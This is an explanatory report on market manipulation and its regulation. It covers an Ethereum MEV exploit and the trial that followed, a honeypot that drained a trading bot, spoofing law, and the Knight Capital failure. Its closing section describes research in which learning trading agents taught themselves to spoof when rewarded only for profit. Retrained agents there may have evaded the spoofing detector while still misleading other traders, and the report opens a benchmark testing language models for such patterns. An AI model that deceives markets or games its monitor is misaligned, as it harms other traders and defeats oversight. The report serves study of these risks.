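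The brothers had set up more than a dozen validators and waited until the network chose one of them to propose a block, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. They then sent out at least eight lure transactions, according to the indictment quoted in Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots*. The lures appeared to be large purchases of thinly traded tokens. The bots responded with bundles that would buy each token first, let the lure raise its price and then sell.

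A simplified example shows why the bots spent so much. A pool holds 1,000 tokens and 2,000 USDC, and a lure transaction would spend 100,000 USDC at almost any price. The attacker already owns 980 tokens, bought elsewhere for about 2 USDC each.

| Step | What the bot expects | What the attacker arranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bot buys 980 tokens for 98,000 USDC | Bot buys 980 tokens for 98,000 USDC |
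| 2 | Lure buys 10 tokens for 100,000 USDC | Attacker sells 980 tokens for 98,000 USDC |
| 3 | Bot sells 980 tokens for 197,980 USDC | Bot could sell 980 tokens for 990 USDC |

The bot calculates a gain of 99,980 USDC but loses about 97,000. Its purchase has driven the price so high that the attacker can sell nearly worthless tokens for almost everything the bot paid. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that prosecutors at the trial gave an example in which a bot paid $2.3 million for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

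To make this switch, the brothers had to read the bots' transactions and then publish a different block. Their validator signed the header with two important fields set to zero. The Ultrasound relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers then kept the bots' purchases but replaced the lures with sales of their own tokens.

The bots' owners had assumed that nobody could separate the transactions in a bundle. Ethereum guarantees that a single transaction either runs completely or has no effect, but this guarantee does not extend to several transactions in a row. The builder and the relay were supposed to keep the bundle together, but this failed when the relay released the bundle to a validator who was free to publish another block. The bots could not prevent this by adding a condition to their first purchase, because a transaction cannot check what will come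 after it.

The network penalised (or "slashed") the validator for its invalid signature. But a validator's entire deposit was then 32 ETH, worth less than $60,000, so the penalty could not have deterred anyone who expected to make $25 million. Flashbots released a fix within 24 hours. Ethereum's validators did not reverse the trades, whereas Hyperliquid's validators later overrode the market price in the JELLY case.

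Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that after the operation, the brothers disclosed a different weakness under the name "Low Carb Crusader". They refused requests to return the money, according to the indictment.

### The draining of jaredfromsubway.eth

The bot jaredfromsubway.eth was among the most active on Ethereum and notorious for sandwich attacks. On 20 June 2026, someone took about $7.5 million from it after presenting it with false arbitrage opportunities. *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, an analysis by the security firm Blockaid, describes a fake market of impostor tokens and rigged pools. The bot detected apparent price differences and sent trades to capture them.

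This trap relied on approvals. On Ethereum, a program can take tokens from someone else's account only if the owner has approved it to take up to a certain amount. Exchanges need such approvals to collect payment. An approval does not expire when the trade ends, so any unused part remains available until the owner cancels it.

The attacker first gave the bot routes on which trading worked as expected, then switched to routes that left its token approvals unused. In one case, the bot approved one of the attacker's programs to take about 92.16 WETH (a token worth one ETH), but the program took none. The fake pools still published the usual records of a completed swap, according to the security firm BlockSec. The bot kept approving other programs in the same way. Over seven minutes on 20 June, the attacker used the outstanding approvals to take the bot's reserves.

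The bot's rule relied on each trade using up its approval. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* identifies the failure to use up or revoke these approvals as the central flaw. A simulation that measured only immediate profit would not have revealed this flaw, because no money disappeared during the trades. The bot could have cancelled each approval before the transaction ended, or refused to approve unfamiliar programs, though that restriction would have excluded many genuine opportunities.

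BlockSec notes that this reversed the usual pattern of approval thefts, in which attackers find a flaw in a program that many users have good reason to trust. Here the bot's search for profit led it to give approvals to programs it had no reason to trust.

Antipov (2026), in *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку*, puts the loss at $15 million, a figure BlockSec repeats. It appears to come from a later claim by the jaredfromsubway account. The transfers on the ledger support a lower figure of roughly $7.4 million. The attacker took 2,035,760 USDT and 2,870,573 USDC, each worth about a dollar, and 1,474.58 WETH, each worth about $1,700 at the ETH price implied by CertiK's figures. The account's claim could include other losses, but the transfers of 20 June do not show them.

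The attacker converted the proceeds into about 4,427 ETH and sent 1,000 of them through Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where money came from, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026). Unlike the Peraire-Buenos, this attacker did not need to control a validator or find a flaw in a relay, because the bot's own approvals were enough to take the funds.

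### The case against the Peraire-Bueno brothers

US prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. They later added conspiracy to receive stolen property. The government acknowledged that nobody had faced such charges over this kind of scheme before. In July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case, as Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025) reports. The brothers had argued they had no fair warning that their conduct was criminal, but the court wanted more facts before deciding that question.

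The trial lasted three weeks that autumn. According to Blockworks, prosecutors called the operation a "bait and switch", and the defence compared it to "stealing a base in baseball". After three days, the jurors could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025)). Prosecutors asked for a second trial, and the brothers asked Clarke to acquit them on the evidence from the first.

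The prosecution argued that the brothers had deceived the traders twice. They made the lures look like purchases while intending to replace them with sales, and they used the invalid signature to trick the relay into revealing the block. Prosecutor Danielle Kudla told Clarke that the lack of terms of service did not matter, because nearly every step was meant to fool the bots. The bots' owners had testified that they would not have allowed the trades if they had known what would follow.

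Other evidence suggested that the brothers had broken more than an unspoken custom. According to its specifications, MEV-Boost was designed to prevent validators from modifying blocks, and Flashbots treated the unchecked signature as a fault to be fixed at once. The brothers had used shell companies, and they had searched online for ways to hide their involvement and for the crimes named in the indictment. This suggests they expected legal trouble, though people may also prepare for a prosecution they consider unjustified.

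The defence lawyer Patrick Looby replied that the lures came with no promise about where they would appear in a block. Ethereum's rules partly support him, because a sender may replace a pending transaction by offering a higher fee. Clarke asked whether the slashing penalty operated as a rule, and Looby called it merely a "disincentive". Ethereum had no legal terms that settled whether the penalty was a price for the conduct or a sign that the conduct was forbidden.

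Prosecutors also said that by acting as validators, the brothers had implicitly promised to behave as honest ones. The advocacy group Coin Center (2025) objected that aggressive competition between validators was normal and that this theory would treat harm without legal injury as fraud. The group worried that the government could invent a code of conduct after the fact and punish people for breaking it.

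The comparison with spoofing helped the prosecution more. Coscia's large orders were real, but the courts held that they misled others because he never wanted them to trade. The brothers likewise displayed purchases they did not intend to make. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), another group supporting the defence, replied that traders on regulated exchanges agree to binding rules that require genuine orders, so others can infer from an order that its sender wants to trade, whereas Ethereum's users have made no such agreement. This difference affects whether the law entitles a bot's owner to rely on the lures, but it does not make them any less deceptive to the owner.

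### The acquittal

Clarke acquitted both brothers of all charges on 16 November 2026. She found that prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the decision it was aimed at. The relay never checked the two false fields in the header, so they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", according to the opinion as quoted by Chowdhary. The money-laundering charge also failed, because without fraud there were no criminal proceeds to launder.

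On this reasoning, people can still defraud a program. If the relay had checked both fields and the brothers had supplied convincing false values, those values would have affected what it released. It is harder to decide whether the signature should also count. The relay released the transactions because the validator had signed, and the relay's designers expected that signature to commit the validator to the block. Prosecutors could therefore argue that the relay relied on a false commitment even though it did not check the zeros. Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, but did not regard that as a misrepresentation.

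She also stressed that the transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Her opinion described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". By contrast, the Norwegian judges who acquitted Veiby and Larsen had found that the pair's trades breached the wording of a market-manipulation law.

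Clarke did not approve of what the brothers had done. She wrote that the question was not whether their conduct was "right or moral", or whether it broke a law that prosecutors had not used. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, had gone further during the trial, writing that if code is law, both the brothers and the bots' owners were playing a fair game, and that he was glad someone was challenging the prosecution.

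Clarke compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who in 2022 used a trick to borrow millions of dollars from the lending platform Mango Markets against nearly worthless collateral. A jury convicted Eisenberg, but another judge overturned the fraud verdict in 2025, partly because the platform had no terms that forbade his conduct. Kudla had argued that the cases differed because MEV-Boost's specifications did describe what validators were not supposed to be able to do.

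The Peraire-Bueno case is over because US law does not let prosecutors appeal an acquittal that follows a hung jury. Prosecutors appealed the Eisenberg ruling, and an appeals court can consider similar reasoning in that case because it could restore the jury's verdict.

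## What regulators and exchanges did, and with what effect

Judge Clarke acquitted the Peraire-Bueno brothers partly because Ethereum had no rules against what they did. Regulated markets have added many rules since 2010. Some ban particular conduct, while others require firms to control their own programs, limit how far prices can move, charge for excessive messages or make orders easier to trace. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few of these rules.

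### The American ban on spoofing

Section 747 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, bans three practices on US futures exchanges. Traders may not buy for more than the lowest price on offer or sell for less than the highest bid. They may not disregard the orderly execution of trades in the closing period. They also may not spoof, which the law defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...".

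The CFTC's 2013 guidance sets a different standard of intent for each ban. Ignoring a better price is an offence whatever the trader intended, though the agency did not plan to pursue traders for a single accident. Disrupting the close requires at least recklessness. Spoofing requires intent, so carelessly sending and cancelling too many orders is not spoofing.

Some firms wanted the CFTC to also require proof of intent to manipulate the market. It refused, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dodd Frank Disruptive Trading Provisions CFTC Provides Final Interpretative Guidance* (2013) explains. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that a spoofer planned to cancel the orders, but not that the price moved. The FCA thought Coscia's orders had not significantly affected prices, but the spoofing charges against him did not depend on whether they had.

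This definition leaves out momentum ignition with real trades and buying ahead of a pension fund, because in both cases the trader wants the orders to be filled. To prosecute momentum ignition of this kind, prosecutors would have to rely on broader laws against manipulation and fraud.

The legal position of small test orders is less clear. Scopino (2015) argues that some high-speed pinging violates at least four provisions of the main US futures law, and compares it to spoofing rather than to front running. The comparison fits pings that the sender hopes to cancel before they trade better than it fits the test orders that Clark-Joseph studied, which traded immediately.

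CME adopted its own rule against spoofing in September 2014. Cornerstone Research notes that the rule also bans orders that a trader intends to modify to avoid execution. That wording fits Sarao's program, which kept moving its sell orders away from the market. US securities law has no express ban on spoofing, so the SEC uses general provisions against fraud and manipulation.

### The European ban on misleading signals

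The EU's Market Abuse Regulation has applied since July 2016, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. It focuses on how conduct affects other people's view of the market, and bans trades, orders and other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Traders can escape liability by showing both that they had a legitimate reason and that they followed an accepted market practice. According to Cornerstone Research, the FCA does not need to prove intent in a British civil case, but a criminal prosecutor must prove some degree of intent.

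An annex to *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014) lists indicators of manipulation for regulators and firms to consider. The list is not exhaustive, and an indicator does not by itself establish manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2021), first adopted in 2015, links the indicators to named practices. In layering and spoofing, a trader places orders on one side of the book that help the trader deal on the other side, then withdraws them. In momentum ignition, a trader places orders or makes trades that are likely to start or strengthen a trend and encourage others to extend it, so that the trader can open or close a position at a better price.

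The Commission also lists "ping orders", small orders used to find hidden ones. This brings European law closer to covering anticipation, but a regulator still has to show that the conduct as a whole was manipulative. The table compares how the two laws treat the main methods described so far.

| Conduct | US spoofing ban | EU market abuse rules |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a large order from public data and trading first | Not covered | Not covered by itself |
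| Sending small orders to find hidden ones | Covered only if the sender intends to cancel them | A possible indicator of manipulation |
| Trading on a stale quote | Not covered | Not covered by itself |
| Selling ahead of a forced seller | Not covered | Covered only if the selling misleads others or fixes an artificial price |
| Spoofing and layering | Covered | Covered |
| Momentum ignition with real trades | Not covered, though other laws may apply | Covered if it misleads others or fixes an artificial price |

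Both laws mainly cover inducing other traders to act. A ban on anticipating other traders would be hard to write, because a market maker that raises its price after several purchases is also predicting what others will do next. Someone who infers a fund's plans from public data has not given anyone false information.

The European approach covers more methods, but traders can be less sure in advance whether an order is allowed, because they have to judge how others will interpret it. The American test depends on the trader's plan, which is easier for the trader to know but harder for a regulator to prove. That test is even harder to apply to a program that learned its behavior without anyone planning it. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), sent to EU governments in April 2026, would amend the European indicators.

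### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review the controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them. The SEC wanted to stop one firm's mistakes from endangering its trading partners and the wider market.

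The rule also ended unfiltered access, and Sağlam's results suggest that this may have reduced some order anticipation, though that was not the rule's main purpose.

Algorithmic trading's best-known failure came on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a software installation mistake cost the firm over $460 million.

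Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller child orders and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting code elsewhere in the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

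In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a setting, or flag, that had once switched on Power Peg. The technician who installed the code missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Orders with the reused flag then activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Because the counting code had been moved, the server kept sending child orders after the customers' orders were complete.

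Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the program was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted holdings and $3.15 billion in short positions. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading and the price moved by over 10%.

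An automatic limit could have stopped Knight's orders almost at once. The positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the system that sent orders. If the $6.65 billion in positions had built up evenly over 45 minutes, the account would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed its limit in less than one second. Knight relied instead on staff to watch a screen that did not display the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy.

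Knight had concluded the previous year that it complied with the rule. Its staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after accidentally using test data to produce live quotes. It fixed that fault but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

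Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Its trading loss was 38 times as large, so Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent such an accident. The harm to others is the stronger argument for regulation. Some investors traded at worse prices, and Knight's partners faced the risk that it would fail.

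Capital limits are much less useful against slow exploitation. Veiby and Larsen's gains from each round of trades were far too small to trigger a limit meant to keep a broker solvent. Timber Hill would have needed a much lower loss limit for each stock, or an alarm for repeated losing trades.

### Europe's controls and the CFTC's abandoned plan

European law is more detailed. Since January 2018, Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading firms, has required firms that use trading algorithms to ensure that their systems can cope with heavy trading, have suitable limits and do not contribute to a disorderly market. Firms must also have controls to prevent the systems from being used for market abuse.

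A technical standard known as RTS 6 requires firms to test algorithms separately from live trading and to limit the price, size and number of orders. Firms must have a kill function that can immediately cancel every outstanding order, and monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds. They must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat before it switches off and a person has to restart it.

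The repetition limit addresses both accidents like Knight's and exploitation like that of Timber Hill. It could have stopped Knight's program from repeatedly filling the same orders, and made Timber Hill's staff check the robot after a run of trades. But a market maker normally repeats its strategy all day, so a limit high enough to avoid interrupting useful trading might never stop a patient opponent.

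In 2022, Citigroup's controls blocked only part of a mistaken order, which shows that firms can have controls and still set them badly. The FCA reviewed trading firms' algorithm controls and reported in August 2025 that the controls had improved but that some firms still fell short. ESMA issued a briefing in 2026 to help national regulators supervise these controls more consistently.

In 2015 the CFTC proposed similarly detailed rules, called Regulation AT. They would have required some algorithmic traders to register, test their programs and use specified controls. The most disputed provision would have let the agency inspect source code without a subpoena. Firms objected that their code was a valuable secret and might be stolen. The CFTC narrowed the provision in a revised proposal in 2016, but the objections continued.

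In 2020, the agency withdrew the plan and instead adopted three general principles for exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply controls to orders before they trade, and report significant disruptions. The change gives exchanges more freedom to update their controls, but the agency has less direct power over the firms that write the programs.

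In the Coscia case, source code was strong evidence of his purpose because his software had different cancellation rules for large and small orders. Investigators could seek that evidence once they suspected him. Routine inspection of source code would have helped more only if officials had the time and skill to find such rules among many ordinary programs.

### Price bands

During the Flash Crash, Accenture shares fell from about $40 to one cent. In response, US regulators and exchanges introduced temporary trading pauses for individual shares and banned the stub quotes that had made such prices possible. In April 2013, they began replacing the pauses with limit-up limit-down rules.

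This system prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% on either side, so a share with an average price of $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies, and at first they were also wider near the start and end of the day.

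The bands had a severe test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a large fall in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds, mostly exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a single share. The iShares Core S&P 500 fund fell by as much as 26%, even though the shares it held had fallen far less.

Arbitrageurs would normally have bought the fund and sold the shares. But many shares had not yet opened or were paused, so arbitrageurs could not be sure what the fund was worth or hedge a purchase. The pauses were meant to give buyers time to arrive, but they also removed the prices that some buyers needed. Arbitrage between futures and shares had also failed on 6 May 2010, though probably for a different reason.

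The bands could also slow a recovery. Suppose a fund worth $95 reopens at $75 with a 5% band, so its upper limit is $78.75. If it pauses at each limit and reopens at that price, it needs three pauses before it can trade above $90. In practice, the auction after a pause can produce a larger jump, and the band moves with the average price.

Exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a pause. A share's main exchange now reopens before the others, and it can extend the pause and gradually widen the range of acceptable auction prices. The price bands make one-cent trades in a $40 share very unlikely, but they don't protect against a spoofer like Coscia, who needed the price to move by only a tick or two.

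### Charges for messages

Some regulators and exchanges have tried to discourage rapid orders and cancellations by charging for them. These charges make speed more expensive, whereas batch auctions and speed bumps make it less valuable. But the charges apply to both a sniper's messages and those of a market maker trying to avoid being sniped.

Korajczyk and Murphy found that the Canadian charge of April 2012 made large institutional orders cheaper to execute and small ones more expensive. The economists Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan studied the same change and found that spreads widened by about 9%. One would expect both results if market makers passed the charge on to customers while large investors gained from less competition with their orders.

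In the same month, the Italian exchange began charging traders who sent more than 100 orders for every trade. Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne found that the quantity waiting in the order book then fell sharply and that trades moved prices more. The eurozone debt crisis was also unsettling Italian shares that spring, so the size of the charge's effect is less certain. Still, neither country's experience suggests that a general message charge makes trading cheaper for everyone.

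A narrower charge might do less damage. In 2013, Italy began taxing high-frequency traders 0.02% of the value of orders changed or cancelled within half a second, if these made up more than 60% of their orders. It exempted market making. The tax did not cover oil futures, but a tax at that rate could have made Coscia's Brent trade unprofitable. His false offers of 214 contracts were worth about $25 million, so the full tax on them would have been about $5,000, compared with the $340 he made.

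A spoofer could avoid this tax by leaving orders in the book for longer, as the traders in the Da Vinci case did. That would give other traders more time to fill the orders, and having them filled is the main risk in spoofing.

### Tracing orders to their source

On anonymous exchanges, a regulator needs to know who sent each order before it can connect a small purchase with a large false offer. Germany passed a law on high-frequency trading in 2013 and from 2014 required firms to label each order with the algorithm that produced it. MiFID II extended algorithm identifiers across the EU in 2018. Firms have to record both the algorithm that decided to trade and the one that executed the order.

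These identifiers can help an investigator find every order from the same program, although a firm can change a program or divide a strategy between several. The identifiers do not show why someone wrote the program, so investigators still need evidence such as Coscia's instructions to his programmer.

Official investigators needed almost five months to reconstruct the single afternoon of the Flash Crash. In 2012, the SEC ordered US exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that would track each share or option order from its origin to its execution or cancellation. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

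The database has been controversial because of its cost and the personal information it could contain. In February 2025, the SEC let brokers stop reporting individual customers' names, addresses and birth years. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for funding the system. The database also excludes futures, so regulators could not have used it alone to detect Coscia's or Sarao's trading, or to fully explain a crash that began in E-mini contracts.

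### Enforcement from JPMorgan to Mingran Wang

In the largest spoofing settlement, JPMorgan agreed in September 2020 to pay $920 million over trading in precious metals and Treasury markets. Its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of false orders over at least eight years, many of them by hand. The total included about $436 million in penalties and $312 million in compensation for victims.

Recent cases have been smaller and often involved thinly traded assets. In August 2025, trader Ryan Cole agreed to pay more than $357,000 over spoofing in options (Chmiel, 2025, *How One Trader's Spoofing Scheme Cost Him $357K in Penalties*).

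In June 2026, the hedge fund founder Mingran Wang pleaded guilty to securities fraud over more than 3,000 instances of spoofing. The SEC (2026) alleged in a parallel civil case that Wang had manipulated over 150 thinly traded American Depositary Receipts, US-traded certificates representing foreign companies' shares. Wang gained about $1.3 million between October 2021 and November 2024, or a little over $400 per instance.

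Wang placed the false orders through one broker and the real ones through another, often in an account in his wife's name, according to a memorandum by Sullivan & Cromwell. Each broker could therefore see only half of the pattern. A database that links customers' orders across brokers is designed to solve this problem, though connecting accounts held in different names takes further work.

Investigators also found notes in which Wang wrote that the "[m]ost important thing is to hide". He planned to randomise the pattern, change stocks and spoof less often, even though he would earn less. Funds use some of the same methods to hide large orders from predatory traders. The notes suggest that the threat of enforcement had reduced Wang's profits without stopping him. He faced up to five years in prison, and his sentencing was scheduled for 30 September 2026.

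US agencies had meanwhile changed their approach to enforcement. In February 2025, the CFTC offered to cut penalties by up to 55% for firms that reported their own violations and cooperated. Its acting chair, Caroline Pham, also promised to end "regulation by enforcement", the practice of using individual cases to set new rules. In May 2025, the Justice Department told prosecutors to focus on the most serious white-collar crimes and offered companies a clearer way to avoid charges by reporting themselves. Neither change ended spoofing prosecutions, as Wang's case shows.

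### What a drop in cases can show

CME published 127 disciplinary notices in 2025, compared with 120 in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *CME Group Disciplinary Activity Remained Steady in 2025*. Notices about disruptive practices, the category that includes spoofing, fell sharply, while those about record-keeping increased. The total rose slightly, so a general reduction in disciplinary work does not explain the fall. CME's staff might have found fewer spoofers or spent more of their time on other violations.

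The number of enforcement cases depends on how much misconduct there is, how much of it investigators find and how often they act on what they find. Suppose traders run 400 spoofing schemes in a year, and investigators find 10% of them and bring cases over half of those, for a total of 20 cases. The total falls to 10 if traders run half as many schemes, but also if investigators find only 5% of them or act on only a quarter of what they find.

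CME's disciplinary notices fell from 158 in 2019 to 68 in 2022, according to Cornerstone Research's *CME Group Disciplinary Notices Held Steady in 2024*, and then rose by more than 80% in a single year. Changes in traders' behaviour are unlikely to be the only cause of such rapid swings. The notices cover every kind of violation, so the totals are weak evidence about spoofing.

A change of leadership can have a similar effect. The SEC brought 30% fewer actions against public companies in the 2025 fiscal year, and 93% of that year's actions came before its new administration took over, according to NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%*. In *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, the lawyer Gerald Hodgkins attributes what he calls a drastic decline in SEC enforcement to the agency's decision to put fraud ahead of technical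 violations. Spoofing can count as fraud, so this policy may not reduce spoofing cases as much as others.

Cases also take years to appear. Wang began spoofing in 2021 and faced charges in 2026, while JPMorgan's settlement covered trading as far back as 2008. A fall in cases in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how much spoofing took place that year. It may partly reflect less spoofing several years earlier, perhaps because Coscia's conviction and JPMorgan's penalty had deterred others.

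Trading records would be better evidence. At Coscia's trial, prosecutors showed how often traders cancelled a large order after a small order on the other side had traded. A regulator could calculate the same figure for the whole market every year, whether or not it brought any cases. If the figure fell along with the number of cases, deterrence would be a more likely explanation. The regulator would have to link accounts at different brokers, or it would miss traders who split their orders as Wang did.

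## Trading agents that learn, and whether they manipulate

Michael Coscia had to explain to a programmer how his software should mislead other traders. If a program learns from its own results, its owner could reward it only for making money and later discover that it had begun to spoof. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually favours those that lead to higher rewards. Its designer chooses the reward and the possible actions, and the program develops its strategy through this process.

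Early research did not test whether a program would find manipulation unaided. In *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard gave a simulated trader manipulative purchases and sales to choose from alongside honest ones, and manipulation earned the most. Later studies gave programs only ordinary orders.

### When manipulation is the best strategy

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, worked out when a market maker's learning program would manipulate the order book without being told to. Their program acts at regular intervals, such as once a second. It can place an order to buy or sell one share at the best price, or place a large order there and cancel it before the next step. It can also trade immediately or do nothing. Before each step, it observes how many shares it holds and whether the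 book is buy-heavy (an imbalance above 1/3), sell-heavy (below −1/3) or neutral.

The reward at each step is

change in wealth − αq²

where q is the number of shares held after the step and α measures the market maker's dislike of inventory risk, the danger that the price will move while it holds shares. Holding three shares costs nine times as much as holding one. The best strategy maximises the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

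None of the program's actions is manipulative by itself, but the program manipulates the market if it has shares to sell, places a large buy order, and then offers its shares while buy orders outweigh sell orders in the order book.

The incentive is visible in Nasdaq data for Apple shares from April 2023. When the book was sell-heavy, an offer at the best ask had a 10.5% chance of trading within a second, and a bid at the best price had a 22.0% chance. When the book was buy-heavy, the chances were 19.1% for the offer and 11.8% for the bid. Suppose the program holds a few shares and the book is sell-heavy, and will stay that way unless a large order tips it. At most one share can trade each second. Three possible plans for the next two seconds are:

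| Plan | Expected trades | Expected change in holding |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a share twice | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Bid for a share twice | 0.44 | +0.44 |
| Place a large bid, then offer a share | 0.41 | +0.03 |

Each trade earns half the spread. The manipulative plan earns almost twice as much as offering shares twice. Bidding twice earns slightly more, but the holding grows, and its cost rises with the square of its size. A market maker who strongly dislikes inventory therefore offers shares twice, while a more tolerant one may do best by manipulating.

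Cartea and colleagues proved that manipulation is optimal for some values of α if three conditions hold: offers trade more often than bids when the book is buy-heavy, bids trade more often than offers when it is sell-heavy, and a large order is likely enough to tip the book. The more tolerant the market maker is of inventory, the more often it manipulates. If it is averse enough to inventory, it never manipulates, because the large order might trade and add to its holding. Manipulation also stops being worthwhile as the spread approaches zero, since the market maker can then sell immediately at almost no cost.

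*Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) tested a later version of the model on six Nasdaq stocks at intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds. The two conditions on how often bids and offers trade held for every stock at every interval. The data showed how often the program's own large orders would need to tip the book, but not how often they would do so. The required rate was between 50 and 80% for most of the stocks, and between 80 and 96% for Cisco and Intel.

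The model also assumes that other traders add orders on the same side as the large order, so the imbalance remains after that order is gone. If they withdrew their orders as soon as the large order disappeared, the large order would not help the program's next trade. The model assumes that the program finds the best strategy, but a real one might not.

### A simulated trader that learned to spoof

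In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) let a program search for a trading strategy by trial and error in a simulated share market. The market contained 500 traders who placed random orders around their own estimates of the share's value, 500 who bought when the price was below their estimate and sold when it was above, and ten fast traders who predicted price moves from the order-book imbalance.

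Byrd first added a hand-written spoofing program, which bought shares, displayed bids just below the best bid and waited for others to raise the price. It then sold its shares and cancelled the bids. Over 1,160 simulated days with various settings, spoofing made a profit and harmed the ten book-readers. It indirectly helped the other thousand traders, presumably because the book-readers had been exploiting them and no longer could.

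Byrd used these simulations to train a neural network to recognise spoofing. The network's input was a sequence of 20 actions, each described only by whether it was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. Its output was a score from 0 to 1, which was higher the more the sequence looked like spoofing.

Byrd then replaced the hand-written spoofer with a learning program. Its reward was its realised profit, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. It could buy immediately, place bids below the market, sell its shares, cancel its orders or wait. After ten simulated days of training it was spoofing, though Byrd had given it no examples of spoofing. A version that could only buy immediately, sell or wait made a modest profit without spoofing.

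Byrd also tried two ways of training the program not to spoof. The first reduced the reward for a profitable trade according to the network's score, so a gain of $100 with a score of 0.9 counted as $10. The second estimated how suspicious each possible action would make the recent sequence look, and made the program less likely to choose the more suspicious actions. The table shows average daily profits per trader in dollars. It omits the book-reader closest to the exchange, which fared better than the other nine.

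| Learning program | Spoofing score | Its profit | Each book-reader | Each value trader | Each random trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 | −32 | 59 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | 3,413 | 10,510 |
| Reduced rewards | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | 263 | 1,268 |
| Suspicious actions less likely | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | 227 | 1,263 |

The gains and losses almost exactly cancel when multiplied by the number of traders in each group. The ten book-readers together lost about $7 million a day because of the unrestricted program's spoofing, but the program received less than 1% of this. Nearly all the rest went to the random and value traders, because the misled book-readers made bad trades with everyone. The court in Coscia's case used the spoofer's gain as a substitute for the victims' loss. Doing the same in Byrd's market would have understated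 the loss by a factor of more than 100, though real firms would probably have stopped trading long before losing so much.

Byrd concludes that the retrained programs made good profits without learning to spoof. The network gave them much lower spoofing scores, and they kept about a third of the unrestricted program's profit. But the nine book-readers in the table still lost about $85,000 each per day, nearly 50 times as much as they lost to the restricted program. The retrained programs may have misled them in ways the network did not detect, or the book-readers may have overreacted to genuine bids. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations, because Byrd defines spoofing by the network's score. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of training can prevent only behaviour that the network detects.

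### Language models with ordinary trading tasks

A language model can trade on written instructions without first learning from profits in that market. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 simulated sessions. Each session represented 12 minutes of trading, and the model made one decision per minute. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker without holding more than 30 lots. Some sessions added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct, and some used controls that rejected certain orders. Separate software raised an alert if the model traded with itself or its orders matched one of three patterns resembling spoofing.

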